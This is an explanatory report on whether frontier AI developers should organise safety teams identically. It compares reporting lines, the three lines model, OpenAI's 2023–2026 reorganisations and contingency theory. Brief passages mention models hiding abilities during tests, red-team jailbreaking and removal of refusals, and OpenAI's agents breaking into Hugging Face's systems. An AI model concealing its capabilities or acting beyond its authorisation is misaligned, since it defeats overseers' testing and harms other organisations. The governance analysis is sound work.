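# Should all frontier AI developers organise their safety teams the same way?

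## What safety teams do and what there is to standardise

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs people to find, assess and reduce the risks of its models, which range from help with biological weapons to systems that escape their operators' control. This work, whoever does it, is the company's safety function. Some developers put the safety staff under the head of research, some give the task to a named risk officer, and some spread the staff across product groups. Company boards and the governments now writing rules on AI face the question of whether all developers should use the same arrangement.

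Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and decisions. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve had done so. At its core, a framework is a promise that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further, and will hold the model back if it can't. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the content of frameworks into risk identification and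 assessment, risk mitigation, and governance, which covers who does the work and who decides.

### From research to incident

The work starts with threat models, accounts of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. The developer derives capability thresholds from these. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and its "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

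Alignment researchers study how to train models to do what their developers intend, and how to notice when they don't. They pass training methods to the people who build the next model, and findings about deception to the testers. Testers need to know whether a model can hide its abilities during a test, because a low score from such a model proves very little. Developers promise little in this area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

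The testers then try to get as much dangerous help out of the model as a determined attacker could. They train away its refusals, connect it to tools and write better prompts. OpenAI treats any single round of this as a lower bound on what the model can do. The testers report which thresholds the model has reached to the people who build safeguards: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and security to stop thieves copying the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The safeguard builders test their own protections and write a report too.

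In release review, someone reads both reports and decides whether to release the model. At Meta, a leadership team asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model. After release, incident response staff deal with stolen weights, serious misuse and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. What they learn should inform the threat models, but written provision for this is weak. Stelling and colleagues scored nine of the twelve developers at 10% or less for having an internal process to identify new kinds of risk after release.

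### What organisational form consists of

At each of these handovers, a finding can get lost or be softened on its way up. How likely that is depends on organisational form, which covers who reports to whom, where staff sit, who may decide or stop what, and who checks the result. It helps to split organisational form into six elements: placement, reporting line, resources, stop authority, access to the board, and assurance.

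A developer might be nine days from launching a new model when a tester finds that, after training to remove its refusals, the model completes most of a network intrusion that its predecessor couldn't begin. The result falls just short of the company's threshold.

She found it because she is embedded, meaning that she belongs to the research or product team whose work she assesses, and had heard over lunch about a late round of training on security code. A tester in a separate department might have examined the earlier version and passed it. But being embedded also means that she is about to spoil her own teammates' launch.

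A safety employee's reporting line is the chain of managers who set her tasks, pay and promotion. Independence is the freedom of safety staff from managers who answer for output, schedule or revenue. She has little of it if her reporting line ends with a head of research whose success that year depends on a launch. Her placement doesn't determine her independence, because she could sit among the researchers while a safety director elsewhere in the company decides on her promotion.

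To find out whether the model stays below the threshold, she needs another week of computing time and two outside specialists. Weak testing understates what a model can do, so if the head of research refuses her request, the company gets a reassuring report and nobody notices that the testing fell short.

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a training run, a release or an operation. Developers give the release decision to quite different people or bodies. In the frameworks that METR compared, Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, Microsoft gives it to the executives responsible for AI governance, and Naver gives it to the board or its risk committee. A right to advise is weaker than stop authority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without it.

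Suppose the executives launch on schedule with a stricter filter. Whether any director hears that the tester disagreed depends on access to the board, particularly through a route that bypasses the executives who overruled her. Assurance comes months later, when someone who neither built nor tested the model checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework and whether the stricter filter worked.

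A company can be strong on one of these elements and weak on another, so a team's name reveals little. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Neither statement shows who now runs the tests or who can act on the results.

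### Same chart, same functions or same results

Organising safety the same way could mean having the same organisation chart. Every developer would then have, for example, a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive, a central safety department, and an audit unit that reports to the board.

A looser standard would require every developer to perform the same functions but let each choose its own structure. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, takes this approach. In the passage that METR reproduces, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing the management of severe risks, for owning those risks, for supporting and monitoring the owners, and for assuring that the whole arrangement is adequate. They may spread these duties across the company "as suitable for the Signatories' governance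 structure and organisational complexity". A rule like this sets a minimum for every developer, which they are free to exceed.

The standard could also cover only results, requiring developers to keep risk below an agreed level by whatever arrangement works. Nobody can apply such a standard yet, although it is the most attractive version in principle because everybody wants the structure to produce safe releases. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that expresses the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10% for measurable safeguard targets, such as a maximum rate at which jailbreaks may succeed. Outsiders who can't measure results have to inspect something else, and structure is at least visible, which probably explains a good part of the interest in standardising it.

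Actual proposals mix these versions of standardisation. Six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The team and the committee are parts of a company's organisation chart. But the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, so most of the structure remains open.

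Much apparent disagreement comes from confusing these versions. Someone who insists that every developer needs independent checks and someone who insists that no two developers are alike could both accept the European list of responsibilities without changing their views. They would disagree only once somebody proposed a particular organisation chart.

### The three lines model

The best-known candidate for a common structure is the three lines model, which comes from other industries. It divides risk work among those who run the activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal auditors who report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022; accepted by *AI & Society* in 2023) applies it to AI companies in detail. Schuett traces the model to the late 1990s or early 2000s and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which bank regulators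 began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

In Schuett's version, the first line is the people who build the models. At a research lab, each project's lead is responsible for its risks, and one senior executive, such as the chief scientist, has ultimate responsibility. The second line is a risk team, with legal and compliance staff, that helps, monitors and challenges the project leads. In large companies, a chief risk officer heads it. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of the first two and reports to the board without going through management.

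AI developers' existing safety teams fit this scheme badly. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility, and he tentatively advises companies against giving them the oversight role. A team that builds safeguards is doing first-line work, even if it feels independent. Even a formal title may not show which role someone has. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's framework whether the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions and also oversees the framework, is one of the decision-makers or one of the people who challenge them.

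Schuett makes three main arguments for adopting the model. It exposes risks that nobody covers because two teams each assume the other is handling them. Auditors catch practices that seem sound but don't work in practice, which he considers one of the best reasons to adopt the model. Directors, who work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, gain an independent source of information inside the company.

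He acknowledges that he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The existing evidence covers only internal audit. His example is a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample is small, and the survey measures only perceptions. Banks involved in past scandals also had versions of the model, though they may have implemented it poorly. Critics add that people in the risk team come to share the outlook of the profit-makers they watch, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and see only what the first line chooses to show them. When several groups are responsible for managing risk, each may also rely on the others to do it.

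*Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*, a 2024 report by Ben Robinson and James Ginns, takes the case further. According to a GPT-4o summary that Pascal posted online in *GPT-4o*, the report describes risk management as ad hoc and fragmented. Its recommendations, according to the summary, are the three lines model with a central risk team under a chief risk officer, and legislation requiring risk management offices, internal audit and annual external audits. This is much closer to a common organisation chart than Schuett's proposal.

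Developers have adopted parts of the model. In 2022 Schuett found no sign that the research labs or the large technology companies had adopted it, although the large companies had internal audit departments. Three years later Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 20% for governance. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive risk officer, no developer had a central function that coordinated all its risk work, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Rules for deciding on a release were much more common, and nine developers scored 50% or higher on them. A company that copied the best governance commitment from each of its peers would have scored 75%, so most of the missing commitments already exist somewhere in the industry.

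These scores measure published commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse. A company whose auditors examine AI risks gets no credit if its framework leaves them out, while a company that neglects its commitments still gets credit for making them. The scores are also becoming out of date. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, and several later revisions. The September 2026 accord brings its signatories closer to the three lines, but it assigns the independent check to an outside auditor and has no separate layer for internal audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observed a similar imbalance in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, with external evaluations and frameworks getting far more attention than assurance inside the company.

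### The case for fitting structure to the firm

The opposing view is that a developer's structure should depend on its size, products and pace. Schuett concedes part of this. He argues that large technology companies should extend their existing risk and audit departments, because a new AI-specific team would blur responsibility. A research lab without such departments has to create them, or give the task to one or two people. He also grants that extra layers of oversight cost money and take time, and that there is no single standard way to implement the model.

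Magic, a developer of coding models, shows how much size and products can matter. Under its framework, as excerpted by METR, the engineering team runs the benchmarks and must immediately tell the leadership and the board if a model passes set thresholds, and one staff member reports to the board every quarter. Magic only has to run the full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model exceeds 50% on a coding benchmark, so a chief risk officer with a department would have had little to oversee before then. The way a company releases its models also matters. A company that publishes its weights can't recall them, so nearly everything depends on the review before release, whereas a company that serves its model from its own computers can still restrict access afterwards.

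In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to a vice president of research and safety, and he justified the change by the pace of development. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report by Wired, quotes him as saying that the company was training models at a much faster cadence, release cycles had shortened, and coordination on safety had become harder than ever. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions on models and launches, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also records. This reasoning is plausible, because a tester who learns of a training change on the day it happens can do more than one who reads about it two weeks later. But Chen was defending his own reorganisation and had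 no results to back it. Shorter release cycles also put more pressure on a manager who answers for both the launch and the objections to it.

The research agenda *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* starts from the premise that regulators can't fully understand the inner workings of these companies, because each one "operates uniquely and with complexity". That is another argument against regulators prescribing how every company organises its safety teams. But the agenda also concludes that companies will have to police themselves to some extent, and that outsiders can trust them only if their internal processes are robust. This is a reason to require certain functions of all of them.

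Chen and Schuett partly agree, despite the labels "integrated" and "independent". Schuett also wants research leads to be responsible for the risks of their projects, and he would presumably welcome safety staff who shape a model early. They disagree about whether the people who challenge those leads can do that job from inside the research organisation, under a manager who also has a model to release.

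## How the main developers arrange safety work in 2026

OpenAI's safety staff have worked under Mia Glaese since July 2026, when she became vice president of research and safety. She was already vice president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, reports to her. By contrast, Anthropic gave its named risk post to its chief science officer, Microsoft runs a responsible AI office from its legal department, and Google DeepMind relies on two internal councils. Outsiders know most about OpenAI because it reorganises often and its former employees talk to reporters.

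### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI had a single trust and safety division until its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), citing a report by The Information. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses humans, and Preparedness on assessing how dangerous the models were.

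OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned. According to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024), he said that disagreements had reached a breaking point and called for cultural change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most kinds of work) and that only about 16 remained by August. He described people giving up one by one as the company turned towards products. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably heard about some of the departures second-hand. If his figures are roughly right, the departures did more damage than the dissolution, because people from a dissolved team can continue their work elsewhere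 in the company.

In September 2024 OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote its stated aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. By February 2026 it had disbanded the team, moved the seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A team of seven with that remit can't have done much of the testing or built many of the safeguards, so disbanding it probably changed little about how OpenAI judged releases.

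The July 2026 change was much larger. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), his work had covered model alignment, systems that use written rules to reward models during training, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Glaese to improve coordination. Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head while the company looked for a permanent one.

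Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research lead. Either the earlier merger left the coordination problem unsolved or the faster pace brought it back. Wired reported Chen's memo on 10 July, a day before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the change was not a response to that attack.

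Glaese also took over while many senior people were leaving. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. By mid-August Achiam had left too, as had the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there for less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds, citing Wired, that the alignment teams for the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". These departures will make it hard to attribute any change in the quality of OpenAI's safety work after July to the new reporting line.

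### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Preparedness team ended in late July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the team had ended and told Constantin that the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain, "our head of safety". As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. The disagreement is over whether several leads with the same boss still make up a team.

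OpenAI had described the work in much the same way before. In July 2024 it moved the head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025, and a spokesperson then said several teams shared the preparedness work, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Early in 2026 the company hired a new head of Preparedness, who was still on its roster in July, as Engadget noted. OpenAI's August statement to Constantin doesn't mention that person. So part of what the Financial Times reported as new may be more than a year old, and the real change may be the loss of a single head below Jain.

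Constantin objects that no single team now assesses a model's risks as a whole. This matters most when dangerous abilities combine. A model might fall just short of the thresholds for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. The lead for each area could reasonably pass it, but a model that can break into computers and also speed up its own development is more worrying than either result alone would suggest. Somebody has to look at both results together. OpenAI says this is the job of Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems.

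Glaese still held the combined post in October, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried. OpenAI confirmed that when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, Glaese wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, said he had worried that METR would get too little access.

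This looks like a drawback of merging the two jobs, since a safety chief with no research duties would have had less reason to guard research secrets. But the evidence is weak, because Anthropic never merged its safety teams in this way and it also tells employees not to share model architectures with METR.

OpenAI also has safety bodies outside this reporting line, including the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The dismissed researchers addressed an open letter to these three and the board, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. By November the company also had a "frontier assurances lead", Lama Ahmad, who explained its programme for outside assessors in an NPR report, which HeadTopics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry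 it won't be enough*.

### Arrangements at other developers

No other developer's internal moves have been reported in this detail, and none publishes a full organisation chart of its safety staff. The public information comes mostly from safety frameworks and company announcements, some of them more than a year old.

**Anthropic** has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first framework in 2023. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. Like Glaese, Kaplan also has a senior research job, but Anthropic has written the officer's duties into its framework, where outsiders can compare them with what the company does. Among Anthropic's safety staff, the alignment researchers work in the research organisation, while the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, belonged to the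 policy division in 2025.

At **Google DeepMind**, committees do much of what a risk officer might do elsewhere. In April 2025 the company described two of them: a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, who led its responsibility work, and an AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist. A council can bring together research, legal and product staff, but it doesn't set anyone's pay or promotion, so it is weak evidence of whom the safety researchers depend on. The top of their reporting line also changed in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, according to Fortune (2026).

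**Microsoft's** safety organisation is the closest to an ordinary corporate compliance function. Its Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, sets company-wide rules that staff in the product divisions apply. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, led the office in 2025 from the legal and corporate affairs department, under the company's president, Brad Smith. Of the large developers, Microsoft has put its central safety office furthest from the people who train models. This distance protects the office from launch pressure but makes it more dependent on what engineers choose to tell it.

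**Meta** broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of the members to the group that built its generative AI products. It has since reorganised its AI work again, around a division called Superintelligence Labs. Meta's framework describes no executive risk officer.

**xAI**, which now operates as SpaceXAI, said in its 2025 framework that it would designate "risk owners", employees responsible for dealing with particular risks. The framework does not describe an executive above them whose main job is risk.

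Two smaller developers add safety duties to existing jobs. The chief scientist takes them on at **Cohere**, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, and engineers do so at **Magic**. With so few people available, the work would often not get done otherwise.

Chinese developers have published the least about who does their safety work. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but none of the twelve safety frameworks that existed by December 2025 came from a Chinese company. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic safety commitments, one of which was to set up safety teams or similar structures. That commitment is vague enough that a company could meet it with two people in any department. DeepSeek has not said who leads such a team or whom that person reports to.

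| Developer | Who answers for safety | Reporting line | Where staff sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety; above her Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Jain to Glaese, and Glaese presumably to Mark Chen | In research, with a lead for each risk area |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan from October 2024) | Not published | Alignment staff in research; capability testers in policy (2025) |
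| Google DeepMind | Two councils, under Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, and under Shane Legg (2025) | Not published | Safety researchers in research |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer (2025) | Legal and corporate affairs, under Brad Smith | Central office, with further staff in product divisions |
| Meta | A leadership team, for releases | Not published | Mostly in the generative AI product group after 2023; current placement not published |
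| xAI | Risk owners for particular risks | Not published | Not published |
| Cohere | Chief scientist, for releases | Chief executive | Not published |
| DeepSeek | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### What the scores for governance measure

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI made what is still the most systematic comparison of these companies by scoring their frameworks. For each of their 780 scores, they gave quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can see how they reached it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

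The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because it described such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0%. The median for having a central risk function was also 0%.

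These scores rate each company's written framework, which can differ widely from its practice. Stelling and colleagues list this first among their study's limitations. Microsoft has had a chief responsible AI officer, with a supporting office, for years, but it got only 25% because its framework says so little about the role. Anthropic got 75% because its framework describes the post well, but the score doesn't measure how much time a chief science officer can give to that post or how he handles conflicts between his two jobs. OpenAI moved its safety teams under Glaese, which could leave its score unchanged because a company can change its reporting lines without editing its framework.

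The criteria also favour one structure, which matters more for the question of whether developers should share one. They come from a risk management framework published earlier in 2025 by Campos and colleagues, also at SaferAI, who assumed that a well-run company has an executive risk officer, a central risk function and internal audit, which is roughly the three lines model. A developer that deliberately spread the same duties among its research teams would score badly on these items even if its arrangement worked better. Stelling and colleagues defend their benchmark by arguing that the public may expect AI companies to give as much assurance as other dangerous industries. That is a fair reason to want the assurance, but it doesn't show that these particular roles provide it, so the low scores aren't evidence that developers with other structures are less safe.

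The median score was further below the industry's best practice on governance than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas much of the science of measuring AI risk doesn't exist yet. If so, weak governance sections are mostly a matter of choice, because a company doesn't need a research breakthrough to write down who decides, who may object and whom the objector reports to.

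The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, covers more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains. Its governance domain largely covers a company's legal structure, mission and treatment of whistleblowers. These affect whether a worried employee can speak up, but a company could score well on them whether its safety staff report to research, to legal or to no particular department. So the index can't show which reporting line works best either.

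### Products, size, strategy or history

If developers fitted their structures to their circumstances, similar companies should have similar structures. Some of the evidence fits this. Magic and Cohere give some people more than one role because the companies are small. Microsoft's central office suits a company that puts AI into dozens of products and already had a large legal department that could run the office.

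OpenAI and Anthropic organise safety work differently even though they are very similar developers. Both train general-purpose models at the frontier, keep the weights private and sell access to the same kinds of customer. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is building a leadership team that he hopes will help the company overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Anthropic has kept one named risk post since 2023, while OpenAI has gone through three separate teams, a merger under research and then another merger. Size doesn't predict the published commitments well either, since Microsoft is much larger than Cohere but got the same score for a risk officer.

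Strategy explains some of OpenAI's choices. Chen's reasons for the July merger were about pace, and the company treats other specialised teams in the same way. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that in November 2026 the company broke up its robotics team and moved the staff into research under Chen and an applied organisation under Brockman. OpenAI had concluded that its general models could handle robotics without a separate structure, and Altman was urging staff to drop "side quests" ahead of a possible stock market listing. This makes it less likely that the July merger was aimed at safety in particular. It also suggests that OpenAI treated its safety teams like any other specialised group, without much thought about whether people who have to raise objections need different treatment.

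The robotics case also helps show who the safety staff are independent from. OpenAI separates research from its applied organisation, so a tester under Glaese works for an executive whose teams want to finish the next model on time, rather than for the executive who runs the products.

Personal history explains at least as much about how these teams are arranged. OpenAI set up its three teams of 2023 after a failed search for one man's successor. It disbanded the Superalignment team as the team's leaders left, and the July merger coincided with Heidecke's exit. Anthropic has passed the risk post from one co-founder to another, which works partly because a founder can annoy his colleagues without endangering his position. A newly hired manager in the same post at another company would not have that security.

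David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, most recently as its safety transparency lead, blames the company's safety problems on its culture, which no reorganisation would fix. His essay, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, argues that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, and that AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear plants do. He is one departing employee, and OpenAI would dispute his description. But his account fits the company's record. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams almost every year, and its agents still broke into another company's systems.

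Developers therefore organise safety work differently for reasons that often have little to do with what suits each company. A company that objects to a common structure because its own suits its circumstances should be able to name those circumstances and explain why its structure changed when they didn't.

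## When a tailored structure should beat a common one

Contingency theory is the main attempt by organisation researchers to identify when a tailored structure should beat a common one. It holds that the best structure for an organisation depends on its tasks, size and surroundings. The theory arose in the 1960s in reaction to management writers who had recommended the same principles to every organisation. If it is right about safety work, and if frontier AI developers differ in the ways that matter, a common structure will suit some of them badly. But the evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests, and even a regulator who fully accepted it could have good reason not to let each company choose its own structure.

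### Which structure suits which conditions

In 1961 Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker placed companies on a scale from "mechanistic" to "organic". In *Towards a concept of dynamic fit in contingency theory*, Klaas describes a mechanistic company as formal, specialised and efficient, and an organic one as informal, integrated and quick to adapt. The more uncertain its surroundings, the more organic a company should be. In a stable market, managers can work out a good routine once and have everyone follow it. When the technology changes every few months, the answer to a question that has to go up three levels of management can be out of date by the time it comes back.

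Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch gave the theory its name in 1967. They found that how a company's structure affected its economic performance depended on its environment. They described structure in terms of differentiation, which is how far departments specialise and so come to differ from one another, and integration, which is how closely they work together. Every company needs some of both, and the right amount depends on how uncertain its environment is. At an AI developer, testers who develop their own methods and standards will notice things that the researchers miss, but they will find it harder to agree with the researchers about what a test result means. A company that separates its testers from its researchers therefore has to work harder to help the two groups understand each other.

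Lex Donaldson later reduced a long list of conditions to three: the size of the organisation, the uncertainty of its tasks, and how much those tasks depend on one another. He also explained how a structure can stop fitting even if nobody changes it. A company whose structure fits does well and grows, but growth changes what it needs, so its results get worse and its managers reorganise. For example, a worried tester who could speak directly to the chief executive at a developer with 200 employees would need a formal route at one with 4,000. The company may discover this only when a warning fails to arrive. In Donaldson's view, managers only have to stay close enough to the ideal structure, within what Klaas calls a corridor, and he did not expect them to find it.

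Misfit is the gap between the structure an organisation has and the one its conditions call for. Van de Ven and Drazin (1984), in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory*, treat it as a distance. Researchers describe an ideal pattern for the given conditions and score a real unit on the same features. If x is the unit's score on a feature, i is the ideal score and w is the importance of that feature, the misfit over all features is

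D = √ Σ w(x − i)²

and performance should fall as D rises. Suppose that on ten-point scales a safety team ought to score 8 for staff discretion and 3 for standard procedures, but it actually scores 5 and 7. If both features are equally important, with w = 1, the misfit is √(9 + 16) = 5.

In Van de Ven and Drazin's model, the best way to organise work depends on how difficult and variable it is. Routine work suits specialised jobs, standard procedures and supervisors who make most of the decisions. Difficult and variable work needs more expertise, more discretion for employees and more communication. People doing it should also confront their conflicts rather than smooth them over or leave them to the boss. Testing a new AI system for dangerous abilities is difficult and variable, so by this model testers should choose their own methods and argue openly about the results.

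### How well the theory predicts performance

Burton, Lauridsen and Obel (2002), in *Return on Assets Loss from Situational and Contingency Misfits*, tested the theory on 224 small and medium-sized Danish firms. They defined misfits with "if-then" rules. For example, a rule might be that a firm has a misfit if its environment is very uncertain and its procedures are very formal. They distinguished situational misfits, in which a firm's circumstances clash with each other, from contingency misfits, in which the circumstances clash with the firm's structure. A firm might have a situational misfit if its strategy needs technology that the firm doesn't have. They used regression to compare the firms' return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what a firm owns.

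Firms with either kind of misfit, or both, earned lower returns than firms with none. Burton and colleagues had also expected each additional misfit to lower returns further, but it didn't. They concluded that a single misfit of any kind may do significant damage. If so, the distance formula is wrong in an important respect, because it counts two misfits as worse than one. A company that corrects two of its three misfits might then gain very little. The article has a one-page *Erratum* (Burton, Lauridsen and Obel, 2003), so anyone using the exact estimates needs both.

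A small Danish firm has little in common with a company that spends billions on computing. The comparison also can't easily rule out that the poor results came first. A struggling firm might, for instance, lose the managers it needs.

Van de Ven and Drazin show that earlier tests had mixed results. Lawrence Mohr studied 144 work units in 13 local health departments to see whether strict supervision worked best for routine tasks and democratic supervision for unusual ones. He found no support for this. The style of supervision mattered more than whether it matched the task. Johannes Pennings found that in 40 branch offices of a brokerage firm, the match between structure and uncertainty made little difference to morale or production. Michael Tushman's study of about 40 research projects in one corporation gave the theory some support, since the successful teams communicated more on complex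 tasks. But in fast-changing surroundings the successful teams also had more centralised communication, the opposite of what he had predicted. This is one small study, but it is a reason to hesitate before assuming, as OpenAI's Mark Chen did in July, that a faster pace of development calls for a particular structure.

Van de Ven and Drazin blame some of these failures on the method. Most researchers test one feature against one condition at a time, although a structure might work because of how its features combine. In their preliminary test, none of 11 features had a significant effect when tested separately, but units further from the ideal pattern overall performed significantly worse (a correlation of −0.25 across 230 units). That distance accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance, so misfit seems to matter, but much less than everything else combined.

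Another danger is defining fit after the fact. Many early researchers found that organisations with a certain technology tended to have a certain structure, and assumed the structure worked because the organisations had survived. They didn't measure performance. By this reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic both have the right structure because both are still in business. Other researchers derived the ideal structure from the same organisations they then judged against it. Van de Ven and Drazin prefer Diane Ferry's approach, which was to derive the ideal from high performers and then test it on other units.

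Klaas also points out that a company may adopt a structure that doesn't suit it yet because its managers expect conditions to change. Its poor results could then be temporary, and comparing results wouldn't show whether the structure was bad or just early. OpenAI could defend its July merger on these grounds, but so could any company that has just reorganised. The defence is therefore weak unless the company says in advance which conditions it expects and by when.

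Organisation theorists also recognise equifinality, meaning that several structures may work equally well under the same conditions. If that is true for an AI developer, the company can't claim that only its own structure suits it, but a regulator who prescribes one structure also needs a reason for ruling out the others, such as making companies easier to compare.

For safety, the biggest weakness of these studies is what they count as good performance. Contingency theorists borrowed the idea of fit from biology, where an organism that fits its environment survives, and Klaas explains that they usually measure a company's ability to survive by its profits. A developer with weak oversight could fit its environment very well in this sense by releasing models quickly and earning more, while people outside the company suffered most of the harm. Its managers might sincerely and correctly believe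 that the structure suits their strategy.

### Perrow's dilemma

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who helped investigate the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, applied similar thinking to safety. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Complex systems need local discretion, because the people closest to a strange event are most likely to understand it, but tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time for discussion and a sensible repair in one place can cause a failure elsewhere. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought no organisation could be centralised and decentralised enough at the same time, so some accidents were bound to happen.

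General-purpose AI models are complex in this sense. Training may give a model an ability that nobody planned, like the one the tester found nine days before a launch. The company partly controls how tightly coupled the work is. Its executives could move the launch date to give that tester another month. After release they have less slack, and almost none if they have published the weights. A developer can therefore avoid much of Perrow's dilemma before release by slowing down, which reactor operators can't do in the middle of an accident.

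*The Safety Leadership Paradox* (Cowley and Denyer, 2016) discusses a reply to Perrow from Nancy Leveson and others in the "system safety" school, who argue that engineers can largely design complexity and tight coupling out of a system. They want project managers and engineers to be responsible for safety, with a powerful and independent safety function to challenge them. Perrow answers that the most advanced systems are too complicated for any one person to understand as a whole.

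The other reply comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Over three years, researchers from Berkeley repeatedly joined the crew of a US Navy aircraft carrier for five to ten days at a time. The crew usually followed the chain of command, but when flight operations sped up, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill, whatever their rank. The crew could switch between centralised and decentralised authority from one hour to the next, so it didn't have to choose only one, as Perrow had supposed it would.

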